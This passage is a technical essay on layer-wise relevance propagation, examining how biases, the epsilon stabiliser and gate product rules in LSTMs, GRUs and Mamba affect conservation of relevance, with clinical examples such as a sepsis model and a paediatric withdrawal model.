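A one-variable function shows how this can hide an important finding. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is a patient's lactate on some scale. The output rises from 0 to 1 as lactate rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a lactate of 2, the hidden neuron is inactive, so LRP-0 assigns the whole output to the output bias and nothing to lactate. Integrated gradients with a reference of 0 assigns all of it to lactate. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss this function and accept assigning the relevance to the bias, as long as the explanation includes scores for the biases. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to argue that a zero score for the input is a defect of gradients. Their argument seems stronger for a doctor's purposes, since a patient with a lactate of 0 would have had an output of 0.

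Removing the biases would prevent them from absorbing relevance. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) states layer-wise conservation only for the case without bias terms, and *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) suggests training a model with all its biases set to zero. But a ReLU network without biases outputs zero when every input is zero, and a sigmoid converts that output to a risk of 50%. If zero represents the average value of each variable, the model would predict this risk for a patient with average values, which is far too high for an outcome that affects 4% of patients.

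### What the stabiliser takes

The stabiliser ε in the LRP-ε rule causes a different kind of loss. If a neuron has no bias and its inputs have a positive sum s, they receive this fraction of its relevance:

s / (s + ε)

If the input contributions sum to 3 and ε = 0.3, the inputs receive 91% of the relevance. The loss compounds from layer to layer, so ten layers with the same ratio would pass on 39%. If the contributions sum to 0.1 with the same ε, the inputs receive 25% after one layer.

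The stabiliser therefore reduces relevance unevenly across the map. Arras and colleagues note that it absorbs relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. A neuron that combines a worrying respiratory rate with a reassuring blood pressure may lose most of its relevance, while one whose inputs contribute in the same direction loses little. So two patients with the same logit can have quite different total relevance in their maps.

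Relevance lost to ε is harder to interpret than relevance absorbed by a bias, because the bias is part of the model and affects the prediction, whereas ε appears only in the explanation. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove that LRP-ε equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, but this holds exactly only if ε is negligible. Whether a value such as 0.001 is small enough depends on the size of the sums in the network.

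The effects of the stabiliser and the bias can also offset each other. If the stabiliser removes 0.2 from the inputs and a negative bias adds 0.2, the map still has the correct total. Comparing totals at each layer, and recording the bias and stabiliser amounts separately, would reveal this.

### Logit or probability

Each LRP step multiplies the relevance from above by a fixed fraction, so starting from the probability p instead of the logit z multiplies every score by p/z. For the patient with a 77% risk, this factor is 0.64, so the scores keep their signs and order.

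For the patient with fast breathing and a 10% risk, the logit is negative and so is the factor. The table shows the LRP-0 scores for that patient from three starting points:

| Quantity divided | Respiratory rate | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.80 | −3.00 | −2.20 |
| Probability | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Probability minus 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.55 | −0.40 |

In the second row, the finding that doubled the patient's risk has a negative score. This happens because, with LRP-0, starting from the probability reverses the sign of every score for any patient whose risk is below 50%, which includes nearly all patients when the outcome is rare.

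Relevance scores can also become very large for patients whose predicted probability is close to 50%. At a logit of 0.01, the probability is about 0.5, so the factor (probability divided by logit) is about 50 and a contribution of 2 becomes a score of 100. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful scores in networks that use it as an activation. They suspected that the cause was the ratio of the sigmoid's output to its input, which can become extremely large when the input is close to zero. ReLU does not cause the problem because its output is zero when its input is zero.

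Bach and colleagues handle probabilities by subtracting 0.5, as in the last row of the table. The factor is then always positive and never more than 0.25, so the scores have the right signs and don't grow without bound. However, this again measures the patient against a 50% risk. Rules that pass on only positive contributions also avoid the reversal, but they divide the probability among the findings that raised the output and give no score to those that lowered it.

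Integrated gradients gives a more readable result on the probability scale. With the average patient as the reference, it attributes all 5.2 percentage points of the rise from 4.7% to 10.0%, after rounding, to respiratory rate.

Logits are convenient because contributions to them add, but the same contribution can change the risk by different amounts. Adding 1 to the logit raises a risk of 4.7% to 12%, and a risk of 50% to 73%.

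Some versions of LRP start from neither quantity. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) presents a method for transformers that sets the starting relevance of the chosen class to 1. Total relevance is still conserved from layer to layer, but it would be the same for every patient, whether the predicted risk was 2% or 90%.

### Many answers with the right total

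Conservation does not determine the scores, even when there are no biases, no stabiliser is needed and everyone agrees on the starting quantity. In the three-variable network of the previous section, LRP-0 gave heart rate, lactate and blood pressure scores of 4, 0 and −1, while the positive-only rule gave 2, 1 and 0. Both sets of scores satisfy conservation at every neuron.

Conservation constrains the relevance values only weakly. That network has six connections and three neurons that send messages down, so local conservation gives three equations for six unknown messages. If a map of 816 cells only has to match a total, 815 of its values can be chosen freely.

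Even an absurd rule can conserve relevance exactly. For example, every neuron could send all its relevance to whichever input comes first alphabetically. In the sepsis model, albumin would then receive the full 1.2 and the other variables would receive nothing. This rule does not depend on the weights, so albumin would also receive all the relevance in an untrained network.

Bach and colleagues give a less contrived counterexample, which divides the output in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. Near the patient in the three-variable example, the network computes 2 × heart rate + blood pressure, with contributions of 4 and −1. The counterexample turns these into 2.4 and 0.6, so blood pressure appears to have raised the output when it actually lowered it. Bach and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many problems, because every input then appears to support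 the prediction. Lee and Millan Arias nevertheless propose the same kind of division where a network adds two signals, arguing that relevance should follow the magnitude of each contribution.

The positive-only result of 2, 1 and 0 has a related flaw. It gives lactate a third of the output, although lactate's two effects cancel, so small changes in it would not change the output. Sarpong and Commey point out that some LRP rules can assign relevance even to an input that has no effect on the function anywhere.

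The scores can also depend on the network's internal structure. Suppose one neuron computed 2 × heart rate + blood pressure directly. It would give the same outputs as the original network for this patient and similar ones, but the positive-only rule would now assign 3 to heart rate and nothing to the other two. Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks with identical outputs for all inputs get identical attributions, and they argue that LRP can violate this because it propagates relevance through the internal layers. LRP-0 in a ReLU network is an exception, since its input scores equal gradient times input and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes.

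Methods with an explicit reference have some of the same freedom, as shown by two examples in which every set of scores adds up correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the inputs at 1 and 3 and both references at 0. Integrated gradients gives the entire output of 1 to the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input one half. They call preferring one answer somewhat subjective. Changing the reference can also change the answer. Sarpong and Commey take the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input one half. With a reference of (1, 0), it gives everything to the second input, because only that input differs from the reference.

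### Large scores that cancel

Conservation fixes the sum of the scores but not their individual sizes, so it does not prevent the large multipliers that LRP-0 produces when inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 5.1 and −5.0, their sum is 0.1, and LRP-0 gives the inputs scores of 51 and −50, which still add up to 1.

Whether these scores are misleading depends on where the neuron's relevance came from. If LRP-0 was applied at every layer, starting from the logit, a neuron with activation 0.1 can have relevance 1 only if the logit changes by 10 for every unit of change in that neuron, so 51 and −50 correctly describe two large effects that nearly cancel. But if the relevance started as a fixed 1, or another rule was used higher up, it may not shrink along with the neuron's activation. Dividing by a small activation is then enough to produce large scores.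 For example, if the relevance stays at 1, a 2% increase in the positive contribution, from 5.1 to 5.2, roughly halves the scores to 26 and −25.

Chefer and colleagues found this problem in transformers, which often add a layer's input back to its output. In their example, the two signals being added are eᵃ and 1 − eᵃ. These always sum to 1, but the relevance of each grows without limit in magnitude as a increases. They rescale the relevance of the two branches so that each receives a total between zero and the whole. This leaves the combined total unchanged, so checking that total would not have exposed the problem.

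A simple warning sign in a patient's map is that the absolute scores add up to much more than the net total, as they do here (101 against 1). A doctor who sees one variable at 51 needs to know that another is at −50, although the gap between the totals does not prove that the scores are wrong.

### The argument for requiring conservation

Given all this freedom, why insist on conservation at all? The case for it can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

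1. An explanation of a prediction should account for all of it.
2. Scores need a common unit, and adding up to the output provides one.
3. Relevance that appears or disappears inside the network distorts the scores, so every neuron should conserve it.
4. Therefore, a sound attribution conserves relevance at every neuron.

Sundararajan and colleagues support requiring attributions to account for the whole output when people use its numerical value and not just the most likely category. Their example is a model that sets insurance premiums, and a predicted risk of death is a similar case. One objection is that the inputs don't explain the whole output, since much of a low-risk patient's logit reflects how rare the outcome is. Adding a separate entry for the bias answers this objection, but it gives up the claim that the input scores alone must sum to the output.

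Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a map with one score per input cannot in general account for the output, even under a loose definition of completeness, if it must also give two patients the same scores whenever the network applies the same weights and constants to both. Many people expect this second property. The conflict arises because a linear model with D inputs has D weights and a bias, which is one number too many for D scores.

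A simple function shows how conserving relevance can conflict with showing a model's sensitivity. It gives its first and second inputs weights of 1 and 3 when both inputs are at most 1, and weights of 3 and 1 when both are above 1. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking reverses, although the same weights apply at both points. One can defend these scores, because the path from the reference to either point passes through the region with the other weights. But they do not show which input the model is more sensitive to at the current point, which may matter more to someone deciding which measurement to watch.

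The premise about units is the strongest of the three. Without some such rule, doubling all the scores would give an equally good explanation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. Arras and colleagues similarly say that global conservation lets one read each score as an input's share of the prediction. But fixing the total sets only the overall scale. A score of 51 is hard to read as a share of 1, and the alphabetical rule also produces scores in units of the logit.

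The premise about individual neurons is the most specific to LRP and the most open to dispute. Integrated gradients reaches its total without conserving relevance from neuron to neuron, and its result does not depend on how the network is connected internally. A defender of LRP can answer that local rules need only one backward pass through the network, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 gradient calculations for integrated gradients. Checking conservation locally also shows where it fails. Ali and colleagues used this to find two components of transformers in which gradient times input failed to conserve relevance, and their replacement rules did well in their tests. This is some evidence that conservation is a useful guide to design, but the new rules also changed how relevance was divided among the inputs, so the tests do not isolate the effect of conservation.

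Even if all three premises are true, they make conservation necessary but not sufficient, because a map produced by the alphabetical rule can also pass the conservation check. A map that fails the check has relevance missing or added somewhere, and its users should find out where. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check, which seems the right description for conservation too.

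Readers can check whether a published map conserves relevance only if the paper reports the starting quantity, the total over the inputs, the amount held by the biases and the amount lost to the stabiliser. For the patient with a predicted risk of 77% in the sepsis model, the starting logit is 1.2, the input total is 4.2, the bias share is −3.0 and the stabiliser loss is zero.

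## Passing relevance back through the gates and memory of a recurrent network

The rules described so far divide a neuron's relevance among the contributions it sums. Gated recurrent networks, such as the breast-cancer network of Yang and colleagues, also multiply signals. LRP therefore needs a rule for products, and some of these rules can give a variable no relevance no matter how much it affects the prediction.

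### One hour in an LSTM

At hour t, an LSTM receives that hour's column of the patient table, xₜ, and its own output from the hour before, yₜ₋₁. Arras and colleagues write the standard version as six equations:

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Candidate (new content) | zₜ = tanh(W_z xₜ + U_z yₜ₋₁ + b_z) |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i yₜ₋₁ + b_i) |
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f yₜ₋₁ + b_f) |
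| Memory | cₜ = iₜ × zₜ + fₜ × cₜ₋₁ |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o yₜ₋₁ + b_o) |
| Output | yₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ) |

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and tanh is a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1. Each W and U is a set of learned weights, and each b is a set of biases. An LSTM has many memory cells, each with its own gates.

Arras and colleagues break these equations down into linear maps, gated products and accumulation. The linear maps are the weighted sums inside the brackets, where LRP-ε works as usual. In a gated product, such as iₜ × zₜ, a gate multiplies a signal. Accumulation is the addition in the memory equation, so LRP can divide the relevance between new content and old memory in proportion to their contributions.

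LRP treats the hours as successive layers of one long network, all with the same weights. Relevance starts from the output at the last hour and moves back through the memory, and at each hour some of it passes to that hour's measurements.

### Dividing a product into shares

If a cell's candidate value is −0.6 and its input gate is 0.9, their product is −0.54. The multiplication doesn't determine how much of that product to attribute to each factor.

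Gradient times input gives the full relevance of a product to each of its two factors, which doubles the total and breaks conservation. An earlier comparison by Ancona and colleagues used ordinary gradients at the products, so Arras and colleagues consider it inconclusive for LSTMs.

Researchers have tried four rules. In the table, g is the gate's value and s is the signal's value. The last column applies each rule to the example when the product has a relevance of 1.

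| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share | Gate 0.9, signal −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional | g / (g + s) | s / (g + s) | 3 and −2 |
| Absolute | as above, ignoring signs | as above, ignoring signs | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Half each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance at the product, so conservation is no basis for choosing between them. The proportional rule resembles the rule for weighted sums, but it adds two numbers that the network multiplies. When the signal is negative, this sum can be close to zero, which makes the shares very large. In one experiment, Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabiliser to 0.2 to keep the proportional rule numerically stable, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules.

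*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) introduced signal-take-all on the intuition that a gate controls how much information passes but is not itself information. The paper answers the objection that the rule ignores the gate by noting that the gate's value still counts indirectly. If the gate in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the product would shrink from −0.54 to −0.06 and receive less relevance from the sum above it. This is true, but the effect appears only in the signal's score, and the measurements that opened or closed the gate receive no relevance for doing so.

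*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that signal-take-all equals gradient times input with the gate held constant. The gradient with respect to the signal is then the gate's value times the gradient with respect to the product. Multiplying this by the signal gives the product times its own gradient, which is the product's relevance. The gate's gradient is zero, so it receives no relevance. The rule therefore explains a version of the network whose gates are frozen at this patient's values. Its scores show what each signal contributed through those gates, but not why the gates had those values.

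### The Taylor argument for signal-take-all

Arras and colleagues also derive the rule from deep Taylor decomposition. Let g and s now stand for the weighted sums before the sigmoid and the tanh. They assume that the relevance of the product is the product multiplied by some constant k:

R = k × σ(g) × tanh(s)

A root point must make this expression zero, and since the sigmoid never reaches zero, every root has s = 0. The first-order term for the gate contains the factor tanh(0), which is zero, and the gate gets no relevance. The term for the signal, with the root at the patient's own g, is

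k × σ(g) × s

This term differs from the relevance that the rule has to distribute, because it contains s where the relevance contains tanh(s). If s is 0.5, the term is about 8% too large. If s is 2, tanh(s) is 0.96 and the term is about twice the relevance. Signal-take-all gives the signal the correct total, which the expansion does not produce. Arras and colleagues note that the term and the relevance would match exactly if the network used the identity function or a ReLU in place of tanh.

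Sixt and Landgraf's objection that almost any explanation can be justified by choosing suitable roots has less force here, since the gate's term is zero at every root. The weak point is the definition of a root. A gate of 0.0001 removes a signal for all practical purposes, but it doesn't qualify as a root because the sigmoid is not exactly zero. The argument therefore compares the patient only with cases where the signal is absent and leaves out the effect of a different gate value. The other three rules have no derivation of this kind.

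### How relevance fades with time

The memory equation determines how much relevance can reach early hours. Suppose the memory at the final hour T has relevance k × c_T, where k is again a constant. The memory is the sum of new content, i_T × z_T, and what remains of the old memory, f_T × c_T₋₁. Dividing the relevance in proportion gives

new content: k × i_T × z_T

old memory: k × f_T × c_T₋₁

Signal-take-all passes the second amount on to c_T₋₁ in full, and the same division applies one hour earlier. After n steps, the content written at hour T − n receives

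k × (f_T × f_T₋₁ × … × f_T₋ₙ₊₁) × (i × z at hour T − n)

The constant k is the same for every hour, and the last factor depends on what the network wrote at the time. Only the product of forget gates depends on how long ago that was. If the forget gate has the same value at every step, the fraction left is easy to calculate:

| Forget gate | After 6 steps | After 12 steps | After 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
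| 0.99 | 94% | 89% | 79% |
| 0.95 | 74% | 54% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 53% | 28% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 26% | 7% | 0.5% |

Small differences between gates have a large effect over many time steps. After a day of hourly steps, a gate of 0.9 leaves only 8% of a stored value, while a gate of 0.99 leaves about 79%.

Arras and colleagues assume for this derivation that the candidate depends only on the current hour. In a standard LSTM it also depends on yₜ₋₁, so some relevance reaches earlier hours through the candidate, and the decline may be less regular.

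### Has the model forgotten, or does the map hide it?

In the simplified network, the fading is correct because the forget gates that reduce relevance in the backward pass also reduced the memory in the forward pass. If a creatinine result added 1.0 to a cell and the gate stayed at 0.9, only 0.08 of it would remain 24 steps later to influence the prediction. A faithful map should show that the model gave the result little weight, even if a doctor might think it deserved more.

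However, an abnormal result in the early hours might also matter by causing one cell to keep another cell's gates open for the rest of the day. Signal-take-all would then give all the relevance to the later measurements that pass through those gates.

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) measured saliency, the size of the gradient for each input, rather than LRP scores. They found that recurrent networks forgot some inputs and that saliency did not show the influence of others. Their artificial records had 100 variables and 100 time steps of random noise. In a known block of variables and times, they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so a network could tell the classes apart only by using this block.

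When the block covered roughly the first 30 steps, a standard LSTM was right 53.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The saliency map did not highlight the block, which is reasonable for a network that had failed to use it. When the block covered steps 30 to 70, accuracy was 98.6%, so the network must have used it, yet the overlap between the saliency map and the block was still 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1.

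They found a similar pattern in brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Networks trained on the rest period alone could not identify the task, but more than 70% of the top tenth of inputs in the LSTM's saliency map came from that period. Removing those inputs reduced accuracy by only 2 percentage points. A modified network ranked earlier inputs higher, and removing its top inputs reduced the original LSTM's accuracy by 6 points, so the LSTM had relied on earlier data that its own map ranked too low.

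These results don't show how often LRP would make the same mistake. The gradient also shrinks when a tanh is near its upper or lower limit, whereas LRP passes relevance through the tanh unchanged. Ismail and colleagues used saliency as a stand-in for more complicated methods, including LRP-ε, but signal-take-all treats gates differently from an ordinary gradient. The experiments do show that a map that is blank in the early hours doesn't prove the network has forgotten them. A hospital could check by inspecting the forget gates, or by changing an early measurement and seeing whether the predicted risk changes.

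### Deleting words and adding numbers

Arras and colleagues proposed signal-take-all in a 2017 paper, where they tested it only against squared gradients and it gave better results. In 2019 they compared it with the other three product rules in two experiments. The first used an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and deleted up to five words from each. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted the most relevant words first, because removing those should harm the classification most. In misclassified sentences, they started with the least relevant words, which should be the strongest evidence against the correct class.

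A companion paper, *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), reports the results on a scale where deleting random words scores 0 and the best method scores 100:

| Method | Correct sentences, most relevant words first | Misclassified sentences, least relevant words first |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute | −1 | −1 |
| Half each | −3 | 3 |
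| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Occlusion (change in probability) | 100 | 100 |

Occlusion scores a word by replacing it with zeros and measuring how the prediction changes. The test does something similar, so occlusion's success is not surprising. Comparing the four LRP rules is more useful. All of them conserve relevance at the product, but only signal-take-all did much better than chance.

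Sentences have no known correct relevance scores, so the other experiment used arithmetic. Each network read a sequence of random numbers, two of which appeared in a separate slot, and had to either add those two or subtract the later one from the earlier one. A correct explanation should give each of the two a score that varies with its value, and give all the other numbers scores of zero.

Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with one memory cell and 17 parameters. The networks trained on sequences of 4 to 10 numbers and solved sequences of 13 or 14 almost perfectly, so errors in the relevance scores were very unlikely to come from errors in the model. The table gives, as percentages, the average correlation between each number and its relevance, and the share of all relevance, ignoring signs, that went to the two numbers.

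| Method | Addition: correlations | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 99.995 and 99.995 | 99.95 | 98.5 and −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Proportional | 0.8 and 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 and −8.4 | 15.0 |
| Absolute | 7.0 and 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 and −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Half each | 29.0 and 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 and −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Gradient times input | 99.96 and 99.95 | 99.7 | 97.9 and −98.8 | 98.3 |
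| Occlusion | 99.99 and 99.99 | 99.8 | 99.0 and −69.0 | 25.4 |

Subtraction is harder because the network has to keep track of which number came first. Occlusion did badly on it, probably because the networks were trained only on inputs with two numbers and behaved erratically when one was missing. The same could happen with a hospital model tested on records with gaps that could not occur in real data.

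In the arithmetic tests, signal-take-all clearly beat the other LRP rules, but gradient times input, a simpler method, did almost as well. This is strong evidence against dividing relevance between gate and signal in a standard LSTM, but weak evidence that LRP is better than gradient times input. The word-deletion tests show a clearer difference between the two methods.

The companion paper calls the arithmetic test necessary but not sufficient. Arras and colleagues found that signal-take-all gave worse results when the LSTM had more memory cells. They suspect that larger networks also use gates to store the numbers themselves, in which case the gates carry information and should get some relevance. The same can happen in the addition task when all the numbers are positive. Clinical LSTMs have many cells and can use their gates this way, so a correlation of 99.995% in a one-cell network is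 a best case.

### An event that works only through a gate

Arras and colleagues then built an example in which the order of the rules is reversed. In a simple game, an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins. The coins earn a reward only if the agent has already picked up a moneybag, and the whole reward comes at the end. An LSTM learned to predict the reward from the sequence of moves and events.

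Picking up the moneybag is essential to any reward, but signal-take-all gave it no relevance and assigned all the credit for events to the coins. The network had stored the moneybag in one memory cell, which opened the input gate of another cell that counted coins. The moneybag therefore affected the prediction only through a gate, and signal-take-all never sends relevance to gates.

The proportional and half-each rules did detect the moneybag and the moves that led to it. A small amount of relevance stayed in the input gate at the first time step, so the totals were not exact. Arras and colleagues illustrate this with individual games and give no success rate over many games, so their results show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

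A clinical model could have the same structure whenever one variable only changes how the model uses another. For example, a sepsis model might use breathing rate. A mechanical ventilator can set a patient's breathing rate, so fast breathing on a ventilator is weaker evidence of illness. Suppose fast breathing produces a signal of 2.0, which the model multiplies by a gate before adding it to the logit. If the gate is 0.9 for a patient who breathes unaided and 0.1 for a patient on a ventilator, the signal adds 1.8 or 0.2 to the logit, so being on the ventilator lowers the logit by 1.6.

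To see how the methods treat the ventilator, let the gate be σ(2.2 − 4.4 × ventilator), where the ventilator variable is 1 or 0. For a patient on the ventilator, the scores are:

| Method | Breathing rate | Ventilator | Gate's bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Half each | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

With signal-take-all, a doctor would see a low score for fast breathing and no sign of the reason. The half-each rule is arguably worse, because it gives the ventilator a positive score although the ventilator lowered the logit. Half of the product's positive relevance, 0.1, goes to the gate. The ventilator contributes −4.4 to the gate's sum of −2.2, so its share is 2 and its score is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Gradient times input gets the direction right but not the total. No score in the table matches the actual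 effect of −1.6, which can be found only by running the model again with the ventilator variable set to 0.

Variables of this type do not always get zero relevance. Arras and colleagues found in 2017 that words such as "not" got relevance under signal-take-all, and that its sign depended on the words that followed. For the class "very negative", the "n't" in "don't waste your money" had a negative score, while the one in "isn't worth waiting for" had a positive score. Such words can get relevance in a standard LSTM because the candidate also depends on the network's previous output, so a word can alter later signals as well as later gates. A trained network's weights determine which route it uses. A ventilator's score could therefore be zero in one hospital's model and large in another's, even if the two models made the same predictions.

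### LSTMs designed for LRP

In response to these difficulties, Arras and colleagues propose changing the network as well as the rule. Their modified cell works as follows, where a is a fixed number between 2 and 4:

zₜ = a × σ(W_z xₜ + b_z)

iₜ = σ(U_i yₜ₋₁ + b_i)

cₜ = iₜ × zₜ + cₜ₋₁

The forget gate is removed, which is the same as fixing it at 1, so relevance no longer fades with time. The candidate is always positive, so contributions to the memory cannot cancel each other and cause the large multipliers described earlier. Negative biases keep the memory from drifting upwards when nothing is happening. New measurements enter only through the candidate, and the gates respond only to the outputs of memory cells, so relevance has a single route from the memory to each hour's measurements.

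One version of the design keeps an output gate, and a stricter version removes it so that data from later hours cannot erase or hide what the memory stored earlier. The simplest version has no gates, and its memory is a running total, cₜ = zₜ + cₜ₋₁. Each hour's relevance is its share of that total.

The moneybag network was one of these modified designs, with an input gate but no forget or output gate. The changes made the network easier to explain but did not help the signal-take-all rule. They removed the theoretical case for it, because the gate and the candidate are now both sigmoids. Neither can be zero, so the Taylor argument has no root point. Arras and colleagues accept that a different product rule may suit these networks better, so the right rule depends on the architecture.

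The memory in these cells can only grow, which is a drawback for clinical use because a patient's condition can improve. The network would need separate cells for signs of recovery, and the output layer could subtract their values. Arras and colleagues say that the modified networks may need more cells to solve the same problems. They did not test whether such networks predict as accurately as standard LSTMs on hospital records, which a hospital would need to know before choosing a network without a forget gate.

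Ismail and colleagues instead use what they call input-cell attention. At each step, the LSTM receives a weighted mixture of all the columns so far rather than only the latest one, so the gradient has a short path to every hour. In their test with the early block, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 100%, and the overlap between the saliency map and the block rose from 0.000 to 0.103, which is still low. The gain in accuracy also shows that the modified network had learned something the original had not, so its map cannot explain the original.

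### Gated recurrent units

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM that has no separate memory. It updates its state sₜ by mixing the old state with a new candidate s̃ₜ:

sₜ = (1 − gₜ) × sₜ₋₁ + gₜ × s̃ₜ

The update gate gₜ appears in both products. If it is 0.1, the unit keeps 90% of its old state at each step, and the relevance passed back through the old state falls to 8% after 24 steps, as in the LSTM. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. Signal-take-all assigns no relevance to either gate, so a measurement that makes the GRU replace its old state gets no relevance for that effect.

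The rule is still the usual choice. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks via Memory Backtracking* (2026) describes it as widely adopted for GRUs and gives the same reason for using it as the 2017 paper, which is that gates control information but are not information themselves.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) show that relevance can travel far back through GRU memory. They simulated an infection spreading among 500 people and trained a network to predict who would be infected. A GRU updated the network's memory of each person after every encounter. Because they simulated the infections, they knew the likely chains of transmission. Their method, which uses signal-take-all in the GRU, scored 0.84 out of 1 for recovering a whole chain, compared with 0.35 for occlusion and 0.13 for gradient times input.

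They reached 0.84 by counting all the relevance that passed through the memory updates caused by an encounter. When they counted only the relevance that arrived at the encounter's own input features, the score fell to 0.56. A map of input scores, like the ones doctors see, corresponds to the lower figure. Masks in the simulation were much like the hypothetical ventilator, since they cut the chance of infection in an encounter from 90% to 10%. But the test scored whole encounters, so it does not show whether the masks themselves got sensible relevance.

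Differences in relevance between recurrent networks are hard to interpret when each network needs its own version of LRP. Navakauskas and Dumpis (2025), in *Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, compared networks that identify sit-ups, walking and stair climbing from a phone's motion sensors. Nearly half of the GRU's relevance fell on a single gyroscope axis, while the LSTM's was spread more evenly over the six sensor channels. Both were accurate, at 97.3% and 98.8%. The networks may have used the sensors differently, but the researchers also adapted LRP separately to each architecture, and they note that other propagation rules might change the results. Running several product rules on the same network would help to show whether the difference comes from the networks or from the rules.

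Some papers avoid passing relevance through the gates. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how long machinery will last, treats a full backward pass through its LSTM as beyond its scope. Instead, it divides relevance among the LSTM's inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their weights. This conserves the total, but the weights are fixed, so the proportions do not depend on the measurements. In a hospital model, this method could give a normal value as large a share as a dangerous one. A paper that reports "LRP for an LSTM" therefore needs to state its product rule.

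### State-space models

State-space models are a newer type of recurrent network that can process long sequences efficiently. One of the best known is Mamba, which updates its state hₜ with these equations:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Aₜ controls how much of the old state remains, Bₜ how much of the new input enters, and Cₜ what the model reads out. They roughly correspond to the forget, input and output gates of an LSTM. All three depend on the input, so the equations contain the same kind of products as an LSTM's.

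*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from gradient times input and identifies three places where it fails to conserve relevance: the activation function, the state equations above, and a further gate that multiplies the result. For the state equations, it treats Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ as constants. This is equivalent to signal-take-all and has the same limitation, because an input that acts only by changing Aₜ, Bₜ or Cₜ gets no relevance through them.

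They handle the further gate differently and give half the relevance to each factor. To compare rules, they deleted inputs from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order, and used the gap between the two results as a score for faithfulness. Higher scores are better:

| Version of the method | Film reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, with half each at the further gate | 1.978 | 4.715 |
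| Signal-take-all at the further gate | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No correction for the state equations | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The half-each rule was no better than chance in the LSTM word-deletion test, but in Mamba it beats signal-take-all. A likely reason is that an LSTM gate is a number between 0 and 1 and can only reduce a signal, while Mamba's additional gate can be larger than 1 or slightly negative. Mamba's gate also comes from the same input as the signal it multiplies, so it can carry just as much information. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say that equal shares stay closer to the direction of the gradient.

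Leaving the state equations uncorrected did far more damage than choosing the weaker rule for the gate. This supports checking conservation at each component, as the researchers did, although the tests used text and photographs rather than patient records.

They also examined how far back relevance reaches in 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). Most relevance went to the last few tokens before each prediction, but some important tokens lay much further back. A larger Mamba model was then tested on finding a passkey hidden in a long text. In one case it produced the right digits, but the relevance fell on the same digits in an unrelated sentence about a room number. A clinical model could similarly predict the right risk from an early value unrelated to the patient's illness, and a map in which relevance faded too quickly going back in time would not reveal the mistake.

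## A paediatric intensive-care model checked against its conservation claim

When researchers use LRP to show doctors which measurements matter, the results depend on their product rule. In *FIR-LSTM*, Song, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied LRP to an LSTM that predicts drug withdrawal in children in intensive care. They write that the method "ensures relevance conservation at every step". Their preprint includes the formulas, so readers can check the claim with a calculator.

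### Predicting withdrawal

Children on mechanical ventilators usually receive opioids and sedatives. If doctors stop the drugs or reduce them quickly, a child can develop iatrogenic withdrawal syndrome, meaning withdrawal caused by treatment. Song and colleagues cite rates of up to 65% among children who receive these drugs for more than five days.

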